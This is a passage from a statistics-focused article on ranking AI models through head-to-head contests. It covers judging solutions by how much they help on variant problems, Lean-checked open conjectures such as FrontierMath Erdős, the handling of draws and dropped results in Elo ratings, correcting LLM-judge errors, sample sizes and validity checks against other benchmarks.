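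| Model used | Right solution scored above wrong one, judge → new method | Top-scoring solution was right, judge → new method |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.0% → 79.2% | 72.1% → 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% → 79.6% | 67.2% → 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8% → 76.2% | 61.3% → 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% → 71.4% | 62.6% → 73.4% |

The middle column is more relevant to a head-to-head evaluation because it covers decisive pairs, with partial credit for ties. Son and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to score answers by quality. The best of these put the right solution first in 67.9% of decisive pairs. The worst did so in only 20.8%, so reversing its verdicts would have been more accurate. The study didn't include a judge that sees both solutions at once, so it doesn't show whether the new method beats pairwise judging.

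The method's advantage over the judge was largest on the hardest problems. The judge did better on an easier set of contest problems, where its top-scoring solution was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the method. If the model can already solve the variants, no solution helps it much, and if it can't solve them even with help, every solution scores zero. Before a contest, the organiser should run the model on the variants without a solution to read and keep those it solves only some of the time.

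### When a wrong solution helps

In the earlier dispute over the number of solutions to an equation, B knew the right rule but miscounted for the prime 17 and answered 1,296 instead of 1,152. Suppose the variant replaces 1,241 with 1,073, which is 29 × 37. A model that reads B's solution can learn to factor the number, apply the rule to each prime and multiply the results, which gives 28 × 36 = 1,008. B's solution could therefore score as well as A's correct one, because the variant doesn't involve the prime that B miscounted.

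The same could happen with one of the research problems, about a group called D₈. A wrong solution correctly reduces the problem to counting objects called left cells, but then counts something else and gets 170 instead of 11,504. One variant is the same problem for a group called E₇. A model that can already count left cells could use the correct reduction and ignore the mistake.

Such cases seem to have been uncommon. Only 8% to 14% of wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem, while two of the four ordinary judges scored 53% of wrong solutions above average. Ties may partly explain the low figures, since no solution is above average when all solutions to a problem score the same.

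A correct solution can also score badly, for instance if it relies on a trick that works only for the original problem or leaves out steps a reader would need.

Son and colleagues have not tried the method on open problems, where nearly all proposed solutions will be wrong but one will still usually score higher. The organiser could guard against this by counting a win only if the solution helps more than having no solution at all. She also needs variants with known answers. The faculty received about $600 for each problem, including its variants and all the solutions. Variants taken from other papers or written by a model also gave good results, but the researchers marked those tests by agreement between models, which is weaker evidence. For open problems, the method is better for deciding which solutions experts should read first than for naming a winner.

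### Sixty-eight open problems and two solutions

In mathematics, the organiser can require a formal proof that Lean can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 still open. He required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

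Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has to prove the conjecture or its negation, so it can still succeed when the conjecture is false.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. One of Astra's results concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n. Astra also disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite networks.

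These are real achievements, but they provide very little evidence about how the models rank. A sign test uses only the decisive problems and measures how surprising the split would be if each model were equally likely to win any of them. Astra and a given rival would each have a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of winning both. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.5, so two equal models would produce a split this lopsided half the time.

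Astra would need six wins and no losses to bring the p-value below 0.05 (2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03). At its rate of 2 in 68, that would take about 200 problems of this difficulty. The four other models can't be ranked against each other because none solved any of the problems.

Astra would have had a third win if the limit had been higher. Epoch didn't yet know Astra's prices, so it metered the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Some attempts therefore cost over $500, and Adamczewski and Bloom later discarded a solution because its $405 cost exceeded the limit. Counting it would have lowered the p-value only to 0.25. The budget display also overstated how much Astra had left, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

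Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five conjectures, at a cost of over $220,000. Five wins to none would give a p-value of 0.06, but the other models didn't get these extra attempts, so the comparison would be unfair.

Astra's two official wins weren't luck, because in repeated attempts it resolved one of the conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four, always for less than $300. If the organiser ran a rival several times on the same two conjectures and the rival always failed, she could be confident that Astra was better at those two, but not at open problems as a whole.

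Less famous problems give more decisive results. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested three models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Opus's lead over Gemini has a p-value below 0.03 however much their successes overlap. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain. The p-value would be about 0.2 if the two models' successes were independent, but about 0.01 if only 60 problems were resolved by exactly one of them.

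Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. GPT-5.5 resolved about 128 of the conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems. To rank models, an organiser should therefore use a large set of lesser-known problems. A small set of famous ones is better for testing whether any model can solve a problem mathematicians consider important.

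### What a proof checker settles

Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, to check proofs. It confirms that a submission proves exactly the given statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, so a persuasive style or an invented reference can't make a false proof pass. The organiser still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which they run, but not the contestant or a judge.

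A formal statement can easily differ from the question it was meant to express. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless subtraction can change what a conjecture claims. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the library that supplied 50 of the 68 statements. Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements in the library. Some mistranslated a clear question, some followed a question that left a condition unstated, and others came from a source that was wrong.

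Firsching and colleagues also audited a fixed set of 100 statements, mainly solved problems and simple tests, and found that at least 14 did not match their sources:

- Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were no easier.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three made a weaker claim than intended, so a model could get credit for less than the real problem.

A weakened statement can produce a false win in a contest. Adamczewski argues that faulty statements are unlikely to give one model a strong advantage. That is reasonable when a model has 147 successes, but if it has only two, one faulty statement could account for half of them.

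The organiser can catch formal statements that don't match the original question by having a mathematician compare the two whenever a model succeeds, as Firsching and colleagues do for open conjectures. Successes are rare enough that this takes little work. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five of Astra's solutions, and he reviewed the 18 statements that didn't come from the library.

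A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write it in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems with an 18-page proof, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra work came from a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. Such a contest therefore also measures how well a model writes formal proofs.

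Some open problems ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that an ordinary program can test without a formal proof. Epoch AI has a separate collection of these and sells access to the testing programs. OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath* page on open problems. An organiser who uses such problems should give both contestants the same access, because a company that can test its model's attempts in advance has an advantage.

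Lean also can't establish whether a result is important or new. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the point about importance when discussing ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Of 100 conjectures that Firsching and colleagues had listed as open, three turned out to have solutions in the literature already, and a model could win on such a problem by remembering the solution.

Open problems also get solved, and later models may have the solutions in their training data. By 29 October 2026, people and models had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions. Epoch's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. For a model whose data included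 all 17 solutions, that would leave 51 problems, and probably even fewer decisive ones.

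## Turning results into a ranking

Suppose models A and B attempt 14 problems. A wins three, B wins one and they draw the other ten. An organiser can report that A leads by 50 Elo points or by 191, depending on how she treats the draws.

### What a draw is worth

Counting each draw as half a win gives A 8 points out of 14, or 57%, and a rating lead of 50. Leaving out the draws gives A a 75% win rate and a rating lead of 191.

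The choice between counting draws as half-wins and dropping them never changes which of two models wins, but it can change which of three ranks first. Suppose model C also played B and had 8 wins, 4 losses and 2 draws. If draws count as half-wins, C is 102 points above B and A is 50 above, so C ranks first. If draws are dropped, A is 191 points above B and C is 120 above, so A ranks first.

Counting draws as half-wins treats them as evidence that the models are equally strong, while leaving them out assumes that they reflect the problem. Where answers are right or wrong, the Rasch model supports leaving draws out. In the first example, counting them as half-wins shrank a lead of 100 Elo points to 49. On the harder problems there, where about 75% of the results are draws, it would shrink the lead to 25. Without the draws, the lead is 100 in both cases.

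*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two assumptions on about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for search and images, where 30% to 40% of votes are draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Four rating systems predicted outcomes 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they skipped updates after draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

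Draws were 37% more likely on the queries that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew, though draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the widest tenth of gaps.

The improvement in prediction is small, and on the search and image votes every system still mispredicted more than half the outcomes. But draws were only weakly related to rating gaps, which is good evidence against treating an arena draw as a sign that two models are equally good.

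Draws can still show whether two systems are close in quality when the gaps are either very small or very large. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano scored answers from several versions of a system, with GPT-5's labels as the standard. The judge gave equal scores in 12 of 14 comparisons between the base system and a "clone", but in only 2 of 20 between the base system and a deliberately unhelpful version. Leaving out the draws would have left only two verdicts in the clone comparison, and both were wrong.

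For problems with definite answers, the organiser should exclude draws when calculating the gap between two models, and publish the share of draws beside it. Counting a draw as half a win is easier to defend for essays or legal memos, where a judge may record a draw because the two answers are hard to tell apart.

She should also fit the ratings to all the results at once. The traditional Elo method updates them after every game, so the order of the games matters. Suppose A and B start level, A wins three games and loses one, draws are ignored, and each update uses the common maximum step of 32 points. A ends 48 points ahead if its loss comes last and 63 ahead if it comes first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same four results puts A 191 points ahead, whatever their order. Updating after every game suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a fixed version of a model doesn't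 improve between games. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes unstable model rankings to Elo's game-by-game updates, and Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, also report inconsistent results with Elo.

### Results that drop out

An invalid problem has no right winner, so removing it does no harm if whoever removes it doesn't know which model benefits. Removing an unresolved dispute can do harm, because one of the models may have been right. Suppose the 14 results came from a match of 16 problems, and the other two were disputes that nobody could settle. If B was right in both, the true score was 3–3.

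Suppose model A should win 60 of 100 problems and model B the other 40. A's solutions are harder to follow, so the experts fail to settle half of the problems A should have won and a tenth of those B should have won. If the organiser drops these 34 problems, B wins 36 to 30. If the experts had failed equally often on both models' wins, A's share would have stayed at 60% and the result would only have been less precise.

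Letting a judge abstain when it lacks confidence carries the same risk, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. It biases the comparison if the judge abstains more often on one model's good answers than on the other's.

The organiser should publish the number of dropped results for each pair of models, with the reasons. She can also show how much they could change the outcome by awarding them all to one model, then all to the other. In the example, A's share would range from 30% to 64%, so the remaining results can't establish a winner. Paying further experts to settle a random sample of the 34 dropped results would narrow that range.

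### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose A deserves to win 70% of the decisive pairs. If a judge misses a share m of A's wins and a share n of B's, the win rate it reports for A is

reported rate = 0.70 × (1 − m) + 0.30 × n

| Judge's mistakes | A's reported win rate | A's reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 147 points |
| Misses 20% of each model's wins | 62% | 85 points |
| Misses 40% of A's wins and 5% of B's | 43.5% | −45 points |

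When a judge errs at the same rate whichever model gave the better answer, the stronger model's measured lead shrinks. The lead can even reverse if the judge errs more often when the stronger model's answer is better. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge makes the organiser more confident in the result without correcting these errors.

If she knew m and n, she could undo the damage:

true rate = (reported rate − n) / (1 − m − n)

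In the last row, this gives (0.435 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 70%. In practice she has to estimate m and n, for instance by asking experts to settle a random sample of 50 pairs from the match. Suppose they award 35 to A and 15 to B, and the judge had chosen A in 21 of the 35 and 1 of the 15. The formula then gives 69%, but with a 95% margin of about 22 points either way, because small errors in m and n have a large effect on the result. She would do better to use only the experts' 50 verdicts, which give 70% with a margin of 13 points.

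A different correction uses the labels more efficiently. On the 50 labelled pairs, the experts gave A 70% of the wins and the judge gave it 44%, so the judge was 26 points too low. Adding 26 points to the judge's 43.5% on the other pairs gives 69.5%. The organiser then averages this corrected figure with the experts' 70%, giving it more weight the more closely the judge's verdicts match the experts'. With the best weights, the margin of error falls to about 11 points, as if she had 67 expert labels instead of 50.

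Dorner and colleagues proved that, given only a random sample of labels and any number of judge verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than this one. They also proved that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, its verdicts can at most double the value of the labels. When they tried leading models of the time as judges on two benchmarks, the gain exceeded that limit only when a strong model judged a much weaker one.

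The limit need not hold when two models are equally good, because each wins only 50% of the time and a judge can easily be right more often than that. The underlying formula still applies. If the judge misses each model's wins equally often, it multiplies the value of each label by 1 / (1 − (2a − 1)²), where a is the judge's accuracy. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, 50 labels are as useful as 78 would be without the judge. Doubling the value of the labels takes about 85% accuracy.

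A judge's high accuracy doesn't guarantee the right order either. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time may put a model's score 10 points too high or too low. Two models could then be ranked in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Using a judge's answers as the answer key is especially dangerous when the contestants are better than the judge. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and every contestant correctly answers every question that the judge does. Each additional right answer then counts as a mistake, and Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking is exactly reversed.

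The labelled pairs have to come from the models being compared, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that this makes comparing models more fragile than scoring one. If the experts can label only the easier pairs, the correction will be based on the judge's mistakes on those and may be wrong for the rest.

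Accepting a little bias can help when there are very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the model's score, but restricts those rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and hesitant verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

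### Estimating each judge's reliability without labels

Two papers from early 2026 try to do without experts by comparing judges with one another. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(a − b)))

Here g is the judge's sharpness. A judge with a large g nearly always picks the stronger model, and one with g near zero picks almost at random. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fits almost the same formula to the probabilities that judges assign to each choice instead of to their verdicts.

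Suppose one judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. For a second judge, both figures are 62%. The first judge's log-odds are twice as large, which implies that the first judge is twice as sharp. One judge's verdicts wouldn't be enough to measure sharpness, because a sharp judge of similar models produces the same verdicts as a dull judge of very different ones. With several judges, the method assumes that each model's strength is the same for every judge, so differences in their verdicts reveal their relative sharpness. If all the models were equally strong, every judge would prefer each model half the time, and there would be no way to estimate the judges' sharpness.

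In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the 95% intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained the true strengths less than 95% of the time. Adding comparisons made this worse, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed biased. The new model's intervals contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time, but the simulated judges followed that model's formula, and real judges may not. Both papers also report rankings closer to human preferences than those from simple averaging.

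The estimated sharpness measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking that best fits all the verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure correctness. If every judge chose the worse answer 70% of the time, the data would look exactly like those from good judges if the models' true order were reversed. The formula would rank the models backwards and rate the judges as reliable.

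Shared mistakes can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose three judges favour long answers and pick B over A 80% of the time, while two careful judges pick A 60% of the time. The best fit puts B above A, gives the three judges a large weight and treats the careful judges' votes as noise.

Real judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

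9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind can never give an organiser the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one. Weighting the judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even when Kohli gave the method the right answers.

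People often disagree about these sentences, so the figures may not carry over to mathematics. However, a task in which the judges chose between two answers also gave about two effective votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes more generally that estimating error rates without labels has traditionally relied on errors being independent. Without independence, the data can narrow each rate to a range but can't determine its exact value.

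More comparisons don't correct a bias that all the judges share. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied corrections for features such as wordiness when the feature is a fixed property of each item being ranked. In that case, the judge gives the same verdicts whether the wordy items are better or the judge favors wordiness. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about which explanation was right. Showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content did help, because it separates the effect of wordiness from that of quality. Checking the correction against ten or more trusted labels also helped.

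An organiser can use a reliability model to give less weight to erratic judges, but she still needs some expert labels to find out whether the judges are right.

### Separate ratings for authors, solvers and problems

MathDuels rates each model separately as a solver and as an author. An organiser can estimate both ratings with one formula:

P(solver succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^(h + d − a))

Here a is the solver's ability, h is the usual difficulty of the author's problems, and d is how much harder this problem is than the author's usual ones.

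Results from only two contestants aren't enough to rank them as solvers. Suppose A solves 60% of B's problems and B solves 40% of A's, and the problems within each set are equally hard. A may be a better solver than B by 141 Elo points, or they may be equally good solvers and A's problems may be 141 points harder than B's.

An outside solver can show whether A is better at solving problems or writes harder ones. If it solves half of each model's problems, the two sets are equally hard and A is the better solver. If it instead solves 60% of B's problems and 40% of A's, the same rates as A and B, the whole difference comes from A writing harder problems. This only works if A and B didn't tailor their problems to each other's weaknesses, because the outside solver may not share those weaknesses.

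Estimating a separate difficulty for each problem can exaggerate the gap between solvers. Suppose A alone solves 32 problems and B alone solves 18, which should give A a lead of 100 points. If the organiser fits the difficulties along with the two abilities, the best fit places each of these 50 problems exactly halfway between the solvers. A is then only half the lead above each problem, so the lead has to double to 200 points to match A's 64% success rate on them. The exaggeration shrinks as more solvers attempt each problem, to roughly 6% with 19 solvers. With only two, the organiser should calculate the lead from just the problems that exactly one of them solved, or assume that the difficulties follow a common bell curve instead of estimating each one freely.

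### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A rating puts every model on a single line, which can't represent a cycle. Suppose a third of the problems are in algebra, a third in geometry and a third in probability, and a judge ranks the models' answers in the same way on every problem in a field:

| Field | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | A | B | C |
| Geometry | B | C | A |
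| Probability | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B in algebra and probability, B beats C in algebra and geometry, and C beats A in geometry and probability. Each model wins one match two to one and loses the other two to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate in every match, but the winner's actual rate is 67%.

A cycle can't occur if all three models attempt the same problems and a win means being right when the other model is wrong. A's wins minus its losses against B then equal the difference between their numbers of correct answers, and those numbers can always be put in order. Cycles can occur only if the setup is different, for example if a judge picks winners by preference, each pair of models gets different problems, or the models write problems for one another.

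Qian and colleagues measure a judge's consistency by the share of all possible trios that form a cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of trios, so a single cycle among closely matched models is weak evidence of anything. They found that judges with few cycles tended to receive high reliability estimates from their statistical model. This lends some support to the estimates, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

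If a cycle persists when the organiser repeats the matches on new problems, she should publish the win rate for each pair and look for the fields that cause it. Readers couldn't tell from three nearly equal ratings that each model usually beats one of the others.

### Adding comparisons to labelled answers

An organiser who has a few problems with trusted answers may be able to get more out of them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, use a model's ability to compare other models' solutions to sharpen the estimate of its own accuracy:

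1. The model answers each labelled problem, and its answers are either right or wrong.
2. It then sees two solutions to the same problem by other models and chooses the better one.
3. Gemini 3 Flash uses the problem, the two solutions and the choice to predict whether the model's own answer was right.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are repeated with ten fresh comparisons per problem, which gives an average prediction.
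5. The model's score on the problem goes up if the first prediction was below this average and down if it was above.

The adjustments average zero in the long run, so they don't bias the score. They make it less variable if an unusually low prediction tends to accompany an unlucky answer.

Dong and colleagues compared estimates from 50 GPQA Diamond questions with scores on the full set of 198. DeepSeek-V3.2 led Gemini 3 Flash by 94% to 92% on the 50 questions, but Gemini led by 90.4% to 84.9% on the full set. The adjusted scores put Gemini ahead by 91.2% to 88.8% when both comparison solutions came from GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek still led, by 90.8% to 89.8%, when one came from DeepSeek-V3.2 instead.

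The adjustment moved all ten models closer to their full scores in both versions of this test. On 15 of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it moved eight models closer to their full scores and two further away. The unadjusted scores of those two happened to match their full scores exactly. For four of five models, the adjustment also did better than using the same number of calls for repeated answers.

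The theory predicts these gains only if the comparison provides information about the particular answer that the problem itself doesn't. Dong and colleagues argue that it does because the same model produces both the answer and the comparison. But if the model answers and compares in separate runs, a chance error in one run shouldn't make an error in the other more likely. An organiser should test the method on problems she can label in full before relying on it. The method also can't help if the problems measure the wrong ability, as the researchers acknowledge.

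### How many problems a comparison needs

In the opening example, A won three of the four decisive results. Two equal models would split four results at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time, so neither the 50-point lead nor the 191-point lead is evidence that A is better.

The table shows how many decisive pairs an organiser needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last column applies if only 14% of problems give a decisive pair, as in the earlier example of two models that solve 10% and 5% of a hard set.

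| True win rate | Elo lead | Decisive pairs | Problems, if 14% are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,904 | about 35,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 | about 5,600 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | about 1,400 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | about 340 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Judge error raises that number further. If a judge credits 20% of each model's wins to the other model, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and the organiser needs about 2,180 decisive pairs instead of 783. For two closely matched models, choosing problems of the right difficulty can therefore save more work than any improvement to the statistics.

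These figures assume that each pair comes from a different problem. Suppose the organiser has 200 problems and collects ten verdicts on each, from different judges and in both orders. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a 95% margin of about 2 points on the win rate. If the ten verdicts on a problem always agree, the real margin is about 7 points, because the other nine verdicts add no information. Sood's dataset is a more extreme case, with 111,400 pairs produced from 480 labelled answers.

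A method called the bootstrap gives a more honest margin if she resamples whole problems:

1. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep every verdict that belongs to each one.
2. Recalculate the ranking, including any correction for judge error.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

If the correction for judge error relies on expert labels, the evaluator has to re-estimate it in step 2 from the labels in each new sample, because treating it as exact makes the interval too narrow. If models see earlier rounds of a contest, the evaluator should resample whole matches. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which problems were sampled, but not for the choice of judges. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with each judge left out in turn and publish any change in the ranking.

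## Testing whether the ranking is valid

Resampling shows how much a ranking would probably change if the organiser reran the contest with other problems, but not whether the winner is better at what she wanted to measure. If she ranked models by the length of their answers, she could get nearly the same order every time she repeated the contest, but that order would not be a valid ranking of mathematical ability.

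### What a repeat can show

The Token Games tests repeatability directly, which is unusual. Henniger and Poesia ran every pairing three times in each playing order, which gave three complete tournaments. The rankings from any two tournaments had a correlation of about 0.95. With 18 models, that means a typical model moved by one or two places.

Single duels were less stable. All three repeats had the same outcome in 61% of pairings, and each model won at least once in 18%. Much of the stability came from models at the ends of the ranking. GPT-4o, which finished last, had the same result three times in 97% of its pairings, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished fifth and sixth.

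All three tournaments used the same rules, so they repeated any distortion that the rules caused. The penalty for invalid puzzles put GPT-5.5 at low effort far below Claude Haiku 4.5, although it scores 91.0% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and Haiku scores 67.2%. More tournaments under the same rules would only have made the organiser more confident that Haiku should rank higher.

Marro and colleagues tested consistency in another way, by estimating the ratings from four fifths of the questions and using them to predict the results on the rest. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver wins. The ratings therefore describe the contest's results well, but this test doesn't show whether its verdicts were correct.

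*BenchBrowser* (2026) compared each benchmark's full ranking with the ranking from a sample of its own questions, to measure repeatability, and with the ranking from other questions retrieved as evidence of the same skill. Agreement with the second ranking was often much lower, and sometimes near zero or negative.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

The usual evidence that a new ranking is valid is that it resembles older ones. The table shows how the ratings in The Token Games correlate with five public benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the published scores, covers only the five highest-rated models.

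| Benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | Top five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 | 0.10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 | −0.20 |
| TextQuests (text adventure games) | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 | 0.40 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 | 0.21 |

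These figures are good evidence that The Token Games ranks models on something related to general ability. They don't show which ability, since tests as different as science questions and adventure games correlate equally well with The Token Games. One of the five tests, SWE-Bench Pro, is also a doubtful standard, because OpenAI judged about 30% of its public tasks broken.

Most of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models, and it nearly disappears among the top five. The last column therefore gives little reason to think the top of the ranking is right, but it doesn't prove the ranking wrong there, because five models are too few for a reliable correlation.

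The first two places show that a result can be repeatable but lack outside support. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by 301 Elo points, and the two kept first and second place in 97% of resamples. Yet none of the five benchmarks puts GPT-5.4 first, and four put GPT-5.5 ahead of it. Henniger and Poesia take the large gap as a sign that their contest separates models that other tests can't. That may be true, but the two models solve 98.9% and 97.6% of the valid puzzles they face, so nearly all of the gap comes from the puzzles they write. The overall ranking differs from a ranking of the models as puzzle writers by only two swaps of neighbouring models. It would be risky to conclude from the overall ranking that GPT-5.4 reasons better.

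The paper also overstates its statistical support by claiming that all 15 correlations it tested remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running many tests. Its own table shows five that don't. Even if all 15 did, that would show only that the rankings are related, which is already expected of a pool that runs from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5.

### How far three tiers will take a correlation

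Marro and colleagues report correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 between their ranking of solvers and three student mathematics competitions from 2025. Some of the eight models lacked published scores, so the researchers ran the competitions themselves and obtained a score for every model:

| Model | AIME | BRUMO | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 95.8 ± 3.6 | 95.0 ± 3.9 | 97.5 ± 2.8 |
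| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 ± 3.9 | 96.7 ± 3.2 | 97.5 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9 ± 4.0 | 90.8 ± 5.2 | 98.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.2 ± 5.6 | 92.5 ± 4.7 | 81.7 ± 6.9 |
| Phi-4 | 20.0 ± 7.2 | 23.3 ± 7.6 | 3.3 ± 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7 ± 6.7 | 27.5 ± 8.0 | 10.0 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 ± 4.7 | 15.8 ± 6.5 | 0.8 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8 ± 4.2 | 16.7 ± 6.7 | 1.7 ± 2.3 |

No model scored between 28% and 81% on any measure. Almost any sensible test would separate the top four models from the bottom four, as the contest did. The researchers describe their ratings as forming a cluster of four strong models, followed by three weaker ones and then GPT-3.5.

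Suppose a contest could sort the models into those tiers of four, three and one but had to order each tier at random. The rank correlation between two orders of n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Random order within a tier of k models gives a sum of k(k² − 1)/6 on average, which is 10 for the tier of four, 4 for the tier of three and 0 for GPT-3.5. The expected correlation is therefore

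1 − 6 × 14 / (8 × 63) = 0.83

A contest that got the top four exactly backwards and everything else right would still reach 0.76.

This calculation fits AIME, where GPT-3.5 comes last. On BRUMO and HMMT, GPT-4o comes slightly below GPT-3.5, which lowers the expected value to 0.79. The reported correlations are only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the tiers alone would produce, and their 95% intervals run from about 0.7 to 0.95.

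The competitions don't establish an order for the top four models. Each competition has a different leader, and the only clear gap is Claude's lower score on HMMT. Even if the contest had ranked the four in exactly the same order as one of the competitions, a random ordering would match it once in 24 tries. The study therefore supports the claim that the method separates frontier models from much weaker ones. The method is meant for comparing the strongest models, but the study provides almost no evidence about which of these four is best.

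Comparing a ranking with real outcomes is better than comparing it with another test, but it still may not reliably order models with similar scores. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared 12 models' ranks on its benchmark with how well they forecast the results of real changes at companies. The correlation was 0.92, and the model ranked higher on the benchmark was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. However, the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the scores from fourth to eighth place were nearly equal. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. Organisers who report the share of pairs ordered correctly should give it separately for models with close scores and models with distant ones.

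### Mixing in problems with known answers

The organiser can learn more by testing her own contest. Before each test, she should write down which result would count against the ranking, so that she can't easily explain away a bad one. *RehearsalBench* did this with five criteria for agreement.

The evaluator should first mix in problems whose answers are firmly established and score them in the usual way, without telling the judge or critics which ones they are. She can then compare the verdicts with the known answers. She should count the judge's mistakes separately for each model, because even if the judge is right 80% of the time, its mistakes can hide or reverse a lead if most of them hurt the same model.

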